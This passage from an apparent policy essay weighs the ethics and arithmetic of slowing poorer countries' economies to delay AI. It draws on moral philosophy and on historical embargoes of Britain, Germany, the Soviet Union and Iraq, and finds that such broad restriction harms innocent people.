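Someone who thinks a year of delay lowers extinction risk by five percentage points could therefore conclude that the benefit roughly offsets losing even a 0.5% share. But reductions that large couldn't continue for long. If AI carries a 20% risk of extinction, four years of delay at that rate would eliminate it.

The comparison slightly understates the case for the restriction, because most of the infants it counts as dying are not yet born, while it counts only people alive today as saved. Adding the roughly 2.6 billion babies expected worldwide over the same 20 years to those saved would shorten the break-even delay to about eight days.

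If AI is only three years away, far fewer infants would die before it arrives, perhaps 54,000. But the ten countries would be only 8% poorer by then, so if they supply 0.5% of the inputs, the delay would be about four hours. That would save about 37,000 expected lives, which is closer to breaking even but still fewer than the infants who would die.

### Counting future generations

Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have come later. Suppose humanity could otherwise last another million years, with about as many people as now, each living about 80 years. There would then be roughly 100 trillion future lives, and a two-day delay would save about 5.5 billion of them in expectation, more than 2,000 times the number lost because of the restriction. The break-even delay would fall from 11 days to a little over a minute.

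Philosophers disagree about whether to count the lives of people who might never exist. Some think that a person who never exists has lost nothing, so preventing happy lives harms nobody. Others think that preventing those lives would be a tragedy so large that the present generation's interests look small in comparison.

However many lives are at stake, a restriction could raise the danger by provoking an arms race or by turning poorer countries against a treaty on AI. Suppose the two-day delay has a 51% chance of lowering the risk by the assumed amount and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected gain is 2% of the original figure, or about 110 million lives. If the odds are reversed, the expected loss is about 110 million lives, in addition to the infant deaths. The two cases differ by only two percentage points, and nobody can judge the effects of a trade embargo on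 AI safety that precisely.

For someone who counts only people alive today, the break-even delay at the same 51% confidence rises from 11 days to about a year and a half.

### When delay itself costs lives

Delaying AI may also lead to the deaths of people it would have saved. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day. He argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could prevent many of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

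His simplest model compares building superintelligence now with never building it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If they kept the yearly death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, they would have about 1,400. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or x is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

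A second model assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time. In it, if research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, people maximise their life expectancy by waiting until the risk falls to about 19%. That takes eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and a little over nine years if it starts at 50%. If the risk is already below 19%, they shouldn't wait at all. In further versions, Bostrom allows for people who dislike gambling with their lives or care less about the distant future, and the best wait for them is usually somewhat longer.

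Counting the deaths that safe AI would prevent raises the break-even delay considerably. If a year of delay lowers the risk by one percentage point, each day of delay saves about 225,000 expected lives. But if safe AI would eventually prevent all 170,000 daily deaths, each day of delay also loses 170,000 lives, and the break-even delay rises from 11 days to 44. If safe AI would prevent only half of those deaths, the break-even delay is 17 days. These figures change little if new medicines take years to reach patients, because the delay postpones them by the same number of days. If AI would prevent all of the deaths but a year of delay lowers the risk by less than about three quarters of a percentage point, delay loses more lives than it saves, even if it harms nobody in a poor country.

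Bostrom expects old, sick and poor people to have the most reason to want superintelligence soon, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. People in poor countries are younger on average, but he finds that they still have fewer years left than people in rich countries. A broad restriction on development could therefore hurt them by keeping them poor and, if cures developed by superintelligence would have reached them, by delaying those cures.

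He also thinks the timing of a pause matters. He advises "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means quickly reaching the ability to build such a system, then pausing for months or perhaps a few years before using it fully, so that researchers can test the actual system. A restriction on poorer countries would do nearly the opposite, because it would spread a few days of delay over many years.

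There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on Bostrom's models. He accepts that a medical breakthrough without superintelligence could justify a much longer wait, but he doesn't estimate how likely one is. He also leaves the interests of future generations to later work. Replying to a reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said he wouldn't endorse its focus on existing people all things considered, although it might deserve a place in a "moral parliament" of different views. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom reads him as mostly favouring a rush and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy.

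### Getting the same days without the deaths

Most moral theories also allow harm only when it is necessary. If two policies would achieve the same good, a government has to choose the one that does less harm to innocent people, even if the more harmful one would still do more good than harm.

Broad restriction clearly fails this test. An 11-day delay requires a 2.6% cut in computing power, wherever the cut is made. Governments could achieve this by holding sales of advanced chips to the leading AI developers 2.6% below what they would otherwise have been. With data-centre spending at almost $1 trillion a year, that would prevent about $26 billion of purchases annually. Chipmakers would lose some revenue and AI companies would reach each stage 11 days later, but no family would lose clean water or income from a garment factory.

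As with Pogge's test, powerful governments can't excuse the more harmful policy by refusing to limit their own companies. A smaller government might have no influence over American or Chinese AI companies, but it could hardly hold back ten other countries either.

The milder policy might also fail, for example if companies found other suppliers. That would be a reason to prefer a more harmful policy if it were much more likely to succeed. A restriction on poorer countries isn't much more likely to succeed, because the leading companies could outbid other customers to replace the small amount of computing power they lost.

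### Whether a restriction does harm or allows it

Many philosophers would object to the restriction even if it were necessary and prevented more deaths than it caused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes one reason, given by the philosopher Warren Quinn. If other people may injure or kill someone whenever they gain more than he loses, his body seems to belong to the community rather than to him. Quinn concluded that doing harm requires a much stronger justification than allowing it.

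A defender of restrictions could reply that poverty was already killing these children, and that a government that stops growth merely fails to rescue them. Philippa Foot's work gives this reply some support. She counted starting or sustaining a harmful sequence of events as doing harm, and removing an obstacle to one as allowing harm. Growth is an obstacle to deaths from poverty, so blocking it might seem to be the milder act of allowing harm.

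Jeff McMahan's examples show why that inference is hasty. Someone jumps from a burning building toward a net that a firefighter has placed below, but an enemy pulls the net away and the jumper dies. The enemy has surely killed him, although he was already falling. In another example, a man learns that his accountant is about to mistakenly give a tenth of the man's income to a starving village, and he phones to stop the payment. He only allows the villagers to die. McMahan counts removing protection as allowing harm only if the person who removes it also provided it, and the protection either needs more help from that person or hasn't started working yet.

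A rich country that cancels a grant for a future power station may be acting badly, but it is withholding its own help. A government that sabotages a factory, or pressures foreign banks not to lend to it, interferes with something other people built. Broad restriction in these forms does harm, so it needs a stronger justification than withholding help does.

Refusing to export a country's own goods is harder to classify as doing or allowing harm. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland treat removing barriers to harm as a separate category, which they call enabling harm. They think people should give up more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, but less than to avoid doing it. On their view, a government needs a stronger justification to ban fertiliser exports than to cut aid, but a weaker one than it would need for sabotage.

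### Poverty as the means

Many moral theories also distinguish harm that someone intends, either as an end or as a means, from harm that is only a foreseen side effect. On these theories, bombing a weapons factory and killing people who live nearby is morally different from bombing their houses to break the country's morale, even if the same number die. According to *Proportionality and Necessity in Jus in Bello* (2015), the traditional rules of war prohibit intentional harm to people who aren't liable to it. The proportionality requirement limits the harm that soldiers may do to civilians as a side effect.

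The infant deaths in the mortality example are, strictly speaking, a side effect, because they don't delay AI. But the poverty that causes them is the means by which a broad restriction works, because a poorer country buys fewer chips and trains fewer engineers. If everyone in the country somehow became rich anyway, the policy would have failed. A limit on AI chips doesn't depend on making people poorer, so it would still work even if every Malaysian became rich.

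So broad restriction also fails this test, because it uses the continued poverty of a whole population as its means. Someone who slows an entire economy to slow AI is relying on millions of people staying poorer than they would have been. A defender might say that the government intends only to keep a few thousand engineers and some investment out of the AI industry, but that better describes a limit on visas or chips.

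### Lesser evils and their thresholds

People can lose their protection against harm through what they do. A man who attacks a stranger with a knife becomes liable to defensive force, so his victim may injure him to stop the attack. An AI company that knowingly puts everyone at risk might be liable to something far milder, such as losing some of its chips. But a baby in Malawi and the baby's parents aren't liable to any harm, so liability can't justify broad restriction.

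Restricting another country's development to slow AI would need a lesser-evil justification, which permits harming innocent people to prevent a much greater harm. The usual example is a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless a bystander turns it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most philosophers think the bystander may turn it, but few think a surgeon may kill one healthy patient to give five others his organs. The required ratio of lives saved to lives lost seems to be higher when harming someone is the means of saving the others, although nobody has shown exactly what it should be.

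Suppose, for illustration, that the ratio is ten to one for side effects and a hundred to one for harm used as a means. Assuming one percentage point a year, the restriction on ten countries would then have to delay AI by 107 days in the first case and almost three years in the second. For delays that long, the world would have to lose 24% of the inputs to AI in the first case and 93% in the second. No group of poorer countries accounts for anywhere near either share.

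Counting future generations would put the numbers far above any such threshold. But thresholds are meant for weighing the claims of people who would suffer harm, and it isn't clear that someone who never exists has such a claim. A philosopher could think extinction terrible for other reasons and still doubt that 100 trillion possible people outweigh a child's right not to be made destitute.

Judith Jarvis Thomson, who made the trolley case famous, later concluded that the bystander shouldn't turn the trolley. She imagined that the bystander could also turn it onto a third track, where he himself is standing, and argued that if he wouldn't do that, he shouldn't turn it onto a stranger. William FitzPatrick objected that morality can't demand such an extreme sacrifice, even when there are strong reasons to save the five. He may be right about trolleys, but his objection doesn't apply to rich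 countries, because they could bear the burden themselves by buying 2.6% fewer chips, which isn't an extreme sacrifice.

### Each person's own prospects

Under contractualism, a theory associated with the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an act is wrong if anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind it. Contractualists compare individual people's complaints one at a time, without adding up small benefits to many people. When an act spreads risk, some contractualists consider each person's prospects before anyone knows who will die.

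About 600 million babies would be born in the ten countries over the 20 years. If 2.4 million of them die because of the restriction, each baby faces an average extra risk of 0.4%. In return, a two-day delay lowers everyone's risk of extinction by about 0.0055 percentage points. The restriction therefore adds roughly 70 times as much risk to each baby's life as it removes, while an adult in Ohio gets the same reduction and gives up almost nothing.

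If the restriction delays AI by 11 days, it breaks even overall but still adds about 14 times as much risk for these babies as it removes. The delay would have to be nearly five months for them to gain as much safety as they lost. If it were shorter, they (or someone speaking for them) could reasonably reject the restriction, because it makes their lives more dangerous to make other people's slightly safer. Broad restriction therefore fails this version of contractualism by a wide margin.

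A restriction lasting 20 years would also change who meets whom and therefore which children are born. Many of the babies who die would never have existed without it, so in a sense it leaves them no worse off. This is a puzzle for theories based on individual complaints, but it doesn't justify the restriction, because hundreds of millions of people, including many young children, would already be alive in these countries when it began.

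### Tiny chances of vast value

The case for the restriction is strongest when it multiplies a small probability by an enormous number of future lives, and many people distrust such reasoning. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that it is hard to say exactly what is wrong with it.

They imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years, with a 99.9% chance of working. This looks like an excellent trade. He then offers 100 years with a slightly lower chance, and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and the chance of getting it by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the promised life is longer than anyone can imagine, the chance of getting it is less than one in 10^21, and the person dies that night.

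Any theory has to accept one of three awkward conclusions. A reckless theory recommends giving up a sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of something sufficiently better. A timid theory allows someone to refuse an arbitrarily large improvement in a prize to avoid a tiny reduction in the probability of winning it. The third kind of theory denies that if A is better than B and B better than C, then A is better than C.

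Timid theories have strange results. Some put an upper limit on how much value there can be. Beckstead and Thomas object that the importance of helping people in extreme poverty could then depend on how many good lives there had been in distant galaxies. Other timid theories give no weight to very small probabilities. The simplest version fails because people can divide any outcome into many slightly different ones, until each is unlikely enough to ignore. Reckless theories have problems too, such as ranking any chance of an infinite reward, however small, above any certain finite reward.

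This paradox doesn't undermine the case for every restriction. On the assumptions above, a two-day delay has about a one in 18,000 chance of preventing extinction, and people routinely take precautions against smaller risks. The problem is clearer for a country like Burundi. Suppose such a country supplies one ten-millionth of the inputs to AI and has half a million births a year. By the same arithmetic, holding it back would lead to about 40,000 infant deaths and delay AI by three or four seconds, which has about a one in a billion chance of preventing extinction. Multiplying that chance by 100 trillion future lives gives more than 100,000 expected lives saved, so the calculation favours keeping the country poor.

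Most people would take this as a reason to distrust the calculation, and they would be right whichever solution to the paradox is correct, because nobody has evidence that can distinguish a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction from a one-in-a-billion chance of causing it.

Moral uncertainty can bring the same problem back. Suppose someone is 99% sure that future generations shouldn't dominate every decision, but allows for the other 1% by averaging each option's value across moral theories. Beckstead and Thomas argue that on this kind of approach, anyone with any confidence in a reckless theory has to act recklessly, because the values it assigns to outcomes are so much larger. Bostrom's moral parliament is one way to avoid this. Each theory gets votes in proportion to how plausible it is, so a theory doesn't gain influence just because the stakes are higher under it.

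### What a government may ask of people

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that there is a limit to what governments may do in the name of future generations. They say the usual longtermist argument "overshoots", because if the loss of future generations matters overwhelmingly, governments should impose extreme sacrifices on people today for minuscule reductions in risk. Voters would never accept this, and Shulman and Thornley think there are also clear moral objections to forcing it on them.

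They propose that governments use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, based on what citizens are willing to pay to reduce their own risk of death. This would still justify far more spending than at present. They describe a set of American programmes against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade, and cautiously assume that these would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. Even at a low value of $7 million per life, and after heavy discounting for the delay in benefits, the programmes would be worth $646 billion.

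These figures also make broad restriction harder to justify as necessary. An 11-day delay lowers the risk by about 0.03 percentage points. At the rate Shulman and Thornley assume, a rich country could achieve a similar reduction in catastrophic risk by spending about $120 billion of its own money.

Their limit protects a government's own citizens, but a government could evade it by shifting the harm to foreigners. American officials who counted only American lives could give 2.4 million deaths abroad no weight. Shulman and Thornley see a case for counting foreigners when officials assess the benefits of preventing catastrophes, and point out that the Biden administration counted harm to foreigners when it assessed climate damage. Officials who count the foreigners a policy would save should also count those it would kill. At the US Department of Transportation's main figure of $11.8 million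 per life, 2.4 million infant deaths come to about $28 trillion.

People who care more about the distant future can still try to persuade others. Shulman and Thornley think governments should also count what citizens would pay for moral reasons. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year to help humanity survive in the long run, that would justify spending about $1.65 billion a year on projects such as refuges where survivors could rebuild after a disaster. This is a much fairer way to act on concern for future generations, because the people who are concerned help pay for it.

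### Acting without reliable probabilities

Every calculation so far has used a guessed probability. Under deep uncertainty, people can't agree on the probabilities or even on how the world works, so they need another way to choose.

A rule of avoiding the worst possible outcome can't decide whether to restrict development, because extinction is possible either way. Comparing how policies would turn out under different assumptions is more useful. Delay might make AI safer, make no difference or make it more dangerous. The restriction leads to infant deaths in all three cases and has a benefit only in the first. Money for safety research could be wasted, but it has a reasonable chance of helping in each case and doesn't depend on making anyone poorer.

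How easily a government can correct a mistake also matters. It can lift a limit on chip sales within days if the limit turns out to be useless. It can lift a broad restriction on economic development just as quickly, but it can't give adults back the schooling they missed as children because of the restriction.

Uncertainty about the distant future is a further puzzle for anyone who thinks doing harm is worse than allowing it. The philosophers Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill point out that almost anything people do will harm somebody in the long run, in ways they can't foresee. A strict rule against doing harm would then seem to require them to do as little as possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Charlotte Unruh answers that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it only when, as far as anyone can tell beforehand, the act raises somebody's risk of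 harm.

That seems right, and it distinguishes helping a poor country from holding it back. An engineer who builds a power station in Malawi might speed up or delay AI by a fraction of a second and can't know which, but a government that stops the power station can be fairly sure that more children will die nearby.

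## What happened when states held back other countries' industry

The calculations so far have assumed that a restriction lasts once a government imposes it. Four well-documented cases show how long governments held back other countries' industry, and with what consequences. Britain wanted to protect its lead in manufacturing, the Allies wanted to stop Germany from starting another war, the Western powers wanted to keep the Soviet military behind their own, and the United Nations wanted to disarm Iraq. None was trying to delay a technology everywhere, so the cases are better evidence about whether restrictions last than about whether they would make AI safer.

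### British workers and machines

Britain industrialised first, and for more than a century its government tried to keep the new methods from other countries. A law of 1718 penalised skilled workers who took their trades abroad. A worker who ignored an order to come home could lose his property and his rights as a British subject. At the time, officials worried mainly about losing iron founders and watchmakers, according to a history published by Grove Atlantic. Parliament later banned exports of textile machinery. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists laws that by 1786 also covered equipment for making paper, glass, pottery and leather goods.

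Foreign governments responded by recruiting the workers. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* describes how John Holker, born near Manchester, spent decades collecting samples and enticing English craftsmen to France for the French government. Samuel Slater, who had trained in a Derbyshire cotton mill, left for America in 1789 and had water-powered spinning machines running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. That was less than twenty years after Richard Arkwright founded his pioneering mill at Cromford. A German manufacturer had already built a copy near Düsseldorf and called it Cromford. American mills had roughly 8,000 cotton spindles in 1808 and more than 2 million by 1840, while Britain still banned exports of spinning machines.

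The bans were very hard to enforce. Smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance against discovery, according to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post based on Jeremy's research. A spinning jenny was also simple enough for a good craftsman to copy. When customs officers in Boston asked the emigrant Samuel Mearbeck whether he had sworn a false oath to get out of England with his cutlery tools, he answered with a joke from a satirical poem, and the officers laughed and wrote it down.

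In 1824, Parliament let skilled workers emigrate, but it did not repeal the ban on exporting machinery until 1843. In between, a mechanic could legally move to Belgium and build a machine that he couldn't legally ship there from Britain. Jeremy concluded that the policy became more contradictory and less enforceable over time. It may well have delayed particular factories by some years, but nobody knows how many, or how much the delay harmed people abroad. The policy also kept some British workers from taking better jobs.

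### Germany after 1945

Allied policy towards defeated Germany came closest to a broad restriction. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill endorsed a plan by Henry Morgenthau, the US Treasury Secretary, to make Germany a mainly agricultural country that could never fight another major war. They soon backed away from it, but part of the idea survived in the orders to the American occupation forces, which Fandom's *Morgenthau Plan* quotes as banning "steps looking toward the economic rehabilitation of Germany".

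In March 1946 the four occupying powers agreed to hold German industry to about 50–55% of its 1938 output until 1949. They banned some products, including aircraft, ocean-going ships and synthetic rubber. Former president Herbert Hoover listed many of the other limits in a report after President Truman sent him to study the German economy in early 1947 (Office of Military Government for Germany, *Military government weekly information bulletin*, 1947).

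| Product | Maximum output under the 1946 plan |
|---|---|
| Steel | 5.8 million tons a year, about 31% of the 1936 level |
| Cars | 10% of 1936 |
| Machine tools | 38% of 1938 |
| Basic chemicals | 40% of 1936 |
| Electricity | 60% of 1936 |
| Textiles | 77% of 1936 |

Hoover argued that Germany could not feed itself under these limits. It had grown about 85% of its food in 1936, but the loss of its eastern farmland reduced that to about 64%. He expected the figure to fall below 60% without large imports of fertiliser. The plan made fertiliser scarcer because it cut the production of nitrogen and of steel, which had supplied much of Germany's phosphate as a by-product. Germany would therefore need to import more than $1.25 billion of food and animal feed a year. In 1936, the light industries that the Allies were more willing to spare had earned only about $800 million from exports, at the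 same prices. Hoover thought Germany could become a pastoral state only if the Allies were to "exterminate or move 25,000,000 people out of it".

Edwin Pauley, Truman's adviser on reparations, disputed some of Hoover's statistics. In a letter to the president, Pauley (1947) denied wanting to turn Germany into farmland and warned against rebuilding it without thinking about the long-term consequences. He noted that the Allies had already agreed at Potsdam to leave Germans enough resources to live without outside help. But they were failing to do so, since Britain and the United States were spending nearly $600 million a year to prevent starvation in their zones.

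In the early months of each year until 1948, rations in occupied Germany fell to about 1,000 calories a day in large cities, and often to 800 in the Ruhr, according to *The Audit of Defeat*, an economic history of the occupation. In the first quarter of 1947, West Berlin's death rate was almost twice the national average. The limits on industry caused only part of this suffering. Germany had also lost a quarter of its territory and taken in millions of refugees, and bombing had wrecked its railways. Steel mills were so short of ore and coal that output stayed well below the legal maximum until late 1948, so raising the limit alone would have changed little.

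The Western Allies also dismantled much less than they had planned. They first listed about 1,800 factories in western Germany, then cut the list to about 1,000 in 1947. Reparations and restitution took roughly 4% of West German industrial capital. The capital stock shrank by nearly another 3% because owners saw no point in repairing plants they expected to lose. Soviet officials removed far more from eastern Germany.

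The Western governments relaxed their limits on German industry partly because the policy was so expensive for them. In three years, Britain and the United States spent $1.5 billion on food for Germany, almost as much as the western zones later received under the Marshall Plan. As a result, Britain had to ration food for longer. Germany's neighbours also needed its machinery and customers. Greece, for instance, had sent over a third of its exports there. By 1947 the American government was also more worried about the Soviet Union than about Germany. That year, Britain and the United States raised the limit on steel in their zones to 10.7 million tons and quadrupled the limit on cars.

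The limits on German industry are probably only a small part of the reason Germany has not started another war. The Allies also disbanded its army, occupied the country and later brought West Germany into their own alliance. Hoover had recommended a much narrower restriction, a ban on making arms, with a few dozen inspectors to check for violations.

### The Soviet Union and CoCom

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc. CoCom also restricted dual-use goods, which are civilian products with military uses, such as computers and precision machine tools. It eventually had 17 members, made decisions by consensus and was never based on a treaty (Congressional Research Service, *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls*). During the Korean War, a sister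 committee placed stricter controls on exports to China, and CoCom absorbed that committee in 1957 (Jamestown Foundation, 2023).

The early controls were close to a general embargo. *The Economic Consequences of Geopolitical Fragmentation* (2024) estimates that barriers between the blocs in 1951 had the same effect on trade as a 48% tariff. But this estimate includes the effects of Soviet policy, which also discouraged trade with the West.

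Some of the best evidence on what CoCom achieved comes from a panel of former officials and other experts that reviewed American intelligence in the 1980s. The panel judged in *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, part of its 1987 National Academies report, that the Soviet Union was about five to ten years behind the West in most dual-use technology and was not catching up.

The Soviet Union stayed behind despite obtaining a great deal of Western technology. A KGB officer code-named Farewell gave French intelligence documents showing that the Soviet acquisition programme had fully met more than 3,500 requests for equipment and documents between 1976 and 1980, about half the total. Some 70% of the items were subject to export controls. One West German dealer, Richard Mueller, used more than 75 front companies. In 1983 he tried to smuggle seven advanced American computers to the Soviet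 Union. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the equipment, but some got through.

Soviet industry often couldn't make good use of what it acquired. Copying a computer chip requires knowing the whole manufacturing process, which an engineer can't work out from the finished chip. Factory managers also avoided new methods for fear of missing their production targets. The American Foreign Service Association's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* cites a 1975 survey, years after Xerox sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers. Many stood unused, and 85% of design offices still copied their drawings by hand.

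The controls probably contributed to the Soviet lag, though they explain only part of it. The National Academies' *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls* reports that Soviet buyers paid at least twice the market price for smuggled dual-use goods and met only about a third of their requirements each year. If the price of a technology halves every two years, paying double is like being two years behind, which is a serious handicap for a government trying to keep up with a richer rival. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* goes further and concludes that CoCom essentially worked.

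The Soviet military had first claim on the best technology, and many of the weapons it deployed were as modern as Western ones. The CoCom embargo may therefore have held back civilian industry more than the armed forces it was meant to weaken. It did not ban food or medicine, and any harm to Soviet citizens was probably small compared with the harm done by their own government's economic policies.

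CoCom outlasted the Soviet Union by more than two years. Its members agreed in November 1993 that a system directed against the East no longer made sense, and they closed it on March 31, 1994, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement, the looser body that replaced it.

### Iraq's weapons

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the UN Security Council banned almost all trade with it. A coalition led by the United States drove out the Iraqi army in early 1991, but the Council kept the embargo to make Iraq give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. UN inspectors destroyed weapons and equipment, and a committee of Council members checked imports for dual-use goods, including chlorine, which purifies water but can also be used as a weapon, and many kinds of pumps and laboratory equipment. By 2002 the committee had put contracts worth more than $5 billion on hold, mostly because of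 American objections.

The sanctions and inspections in Iraq worked better than most governments realised. An American-led team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion concluded that the country had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons the same year. Iraq still evaded the embargo, making around $11 billion from illegal trade, much of it by selling oil to its neighbours. But Saddam Hussein wanted the sanctions lifted more than he wanted the weapons back immediately, and inspections and import checks made it difficult to rebuild them in secret.

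The success did not prevent a war, because the governments enforcing the embargo couldn't tell that Iraq had disarmed. The inspectors left in 1998 and did not return for four years. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded, mainly on the grounds that Iraq still had banned weapons. The UN lifted most of the sanctions after Saddam fell.

### How many Iraqi children died

Iraq imported about 70% of its food before the embargo, and bombing in 1991 damaged its water, sewage and electricity systems. *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (Dyson and Cetorelli, 2017) traces how researchers came to believe that the sanctions had killed half a million children.

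A small survey in Baghdad in 1995 led to an estimate of 567,000 child deaths. The Iraqi government had supplied the interviewers. When teams with foreign supervisors reinterviewed the same women in 1996 and 1997, they couldn't confirm many of the deaths and found that some had been miscarriages or stillbirths.

In 1999, UNICEF, the UN children's agency, published a much larger survey that seemed conclusive, although the Iraqi government had again provided the field staff. A panel of experts found nothing wrong with it. The results suggested that in the parts of Iraq that Saddam controlled, deaths of children under five had risen from 56 per 1,000 births in 1984–89 to 131 in 1994–99. UNICEF's director said that 500,000 fewer children would have died between 1991 and 1998 if mortality had kept falling as it did in the 1980s.

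Three large surveys after Saddam's fall found a much lower death rate, about 40 per 1,000 in the late 1990s, with only a slight increase in 1991. Dyson and Cetorelli conclude that the Iraqi government rigged the UNICEF survey to get the sanctions lifted, either by pressuring the interviewers or by altering the data afterwards. The UN has since raised its estimate of Iraqi life expectancy in 2000–05 from 57 years to 70.

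The later surveys have weaknesses too. The organisers of the first, in 2004, thought families were reporting too few deaths, so they interviewed every household again. But all three surveys agree fairly closely, and it seems unlikely that they all missed a doubling of child mortality. Other estimates made before most of this evidence was available differed widely. *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children* cites one of 380,000 to 480,000 extra deaths between 1991 and 1998, and another of no more than 68,000 between 1991 and 1996.

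The sanctions could still have caused many child deaths even if Iraq's child mortality rate held steady, because rates were falling in neighbouring countries and might have fallen in Iraq too. If the rate would have averaged 30 per 1,000 births without sanctions instead of 40, then with about 750,000 births a year, the difference would be 7,500 deaths a year, or 90,000 over 12 years. The true number could be much lower or higher, because it is hard to separate the effects of the embargo from those of war and misrule. The economist Michael Spagat, a leading critic of the inflated figures, accepted in an exchange on ZNetwork that sanctions and war had probably contributed to Iraq's slow progress.

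People on opposing sides used the false figures to justify war. In August 1996 Osama bin Laden cited the deaths of 600,000 Iraqi children when he declared war on the United States, and he later gave the sanctions as one of his main justifications for the attacks of September 11, 2001, according to Pacific Standard's *The Iraq Sanctions Myth*. Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, used the UNICEF death rate in 2010 to defend the invasion of Iraq. A government under a broad restriction has a strong incentive to exaggerate the harm, and people abroad will tend to believe the exaggeration because some of the harm is real.

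### Why embargoes weaken

Countries that enforce an embargo together usually want different things from it. Some British officials and manufacturers supported limits on German industries that competed with their own. Jordan and Turkey bought Iraqi oil despite being friendly with the United States. In CoCom, the United States controlled 27 categories of goods that the committee as a whole did not, and wanted foreign companies to ask its permission before reselling American products. Most of its allies thought this infringed their sovereignty and would not help enforce it. According to The Insider, some members became more relaxed about the embargo when relations with Moscow improved in the 1970s.

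Exporters in the restricting country also lose business. A consultant's study for the National Academies panel estimated that American controls cost the United States about $9 billion in 1985. Lost sales to other Western countries made up $5.9 billion of this, and lost sales to the Soviet bloc only $1.4 billion. The panel did not rely on these figures, which compared the American rules with a system in which every CoCom member had the same rules. The Pentagon official Stephen Bryen rejected the panel's criticism, calling the controls "a very effective program" (*High-Tech Curbs Backed*, Los Angeles Times, 1987).

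Scientific instruments containing microprocessors provide more direct evidence. The United States relaxed its controls on many of these in April 1984 and restored them eight months later. After adjusting for exchange rates and other factors, the panel found that exports of the instruments, most of which were not bound for the Soviet Union, rose about 7% above the expected level and then fell 12% below it.

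Buyers who can't rely on a supplier look for another one or make the product themselves. In the panel's survey of American exporters, 38% had customers who said they would prefer a non-American supplier to avoid the controls. During the Industrial Revolution, British manufacturers complained that the bans reduced their market and encouraged other countries to develop their own industries (Grace's Guide, *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution*). Chinese investment in AI chips is a recent example of the second effect.

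Enforcement also gets harder as a technology spreads. By 1985 about 40% of American manufactured exports needed some form of special licence, partly because officials classed many products as computers if they contained a microprocessor. Applications for individual licences had risen by more than 70% in four years, and 90% of them were for exports to non-communist countries. One American customs officer told the National Academies panel, "We spend most of our time chasing after PCs." More countries were also learning to make the restricted goods. The panel named India, Singapore and Brazil as possible sources outside CoCom, and its full report, *Balancing the National Interest*, recommended a common system that would in time include such countries.

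Export controls have continued to broaden since the Cold War. *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that the share of American exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024.

CoCom lasted 45 years despite these problems, partly because the Soviet Union had cut itself off from the world economy. Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War?* points out that this isolation made the embargo easier to enforce. Modern China is much more connected and innovative, and The Foreign Service Journal (2025) warns that the Cold War approach will not be enough against it. Most poorer countries are less innovative than China, but they trade with almost everyone, so restricting their whole economies would require the cooperation of far more governments than CoCom had.

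### Restricting industry until AI is safe

An embargo to delay AI would have one big advantage over the British bans, because advanced chips are much harder to copy than a spinning jenny. The Soviet experience suggests that a country can obtain thousands of foreign products and still fail to build a competitive chip industry. But a finished AI model is a set of files, and a thief who copies them can run the model with enough chips, without knowing how the developer made it. The National Academies panel considered espionage the Soviet Union's most valuable source of technology, and export controls offered no solution to it.

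CoCom's success also depended on continued Western progress. The panel thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to close much of the gap as long as the West kept innovating rapidly. But preserving a lead doesn't delay the most advanced AI, and if the leading countries also slowed down, their rival could catch up more easily.

The Iraqi case is more encouraging, because a government gave up weapons under outside pressure. Even the broad embargo probably helped, because Saddam wanted it to end. But he knew roughly what he had to do to end it. A country like Malawi has no frontier AI to give up, so it could do nothing to satisfy governments that were holding back its economy to slow AI elsewhere. The restriction would be useless for bargaining and would end only when somebody decided that AI was safe.

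Only Germany and Iraq faced restrictions chiefly because of their past aggression. The Allies controlled German territory after defeating Germany, and the Security Council had a widely accepted reason to act against Iraq after it invaded Kuwait. Poorer countries have done nothing comparable, so governments restricting them would lack that authority and, in most cases, access for inspectors. They would also struggle to keep their own voters' support. Within two and a half years of defeating Nazi Germany, Britain and the United States were paying to feed Germans and had raised the limits on German industry. British and American citizens probably would not tolerate similar hunger for longer among people who had never attacked anyone.

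Broad restrictions have to last longer than narrow ones to slow AI, which makes them harder to sustain. A government that needs five more years for safety research might reasonably hope to keep most advanced chips from one buyer for that long. Slowing a poor country's whole economy would hardly affect AI in five years, so the restriction would have to last for decades. In that time, smugglers would find new routes, allies would lose interest and other countries would learn to make the restricted goods.

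## Other ways to manage dangerous technologies

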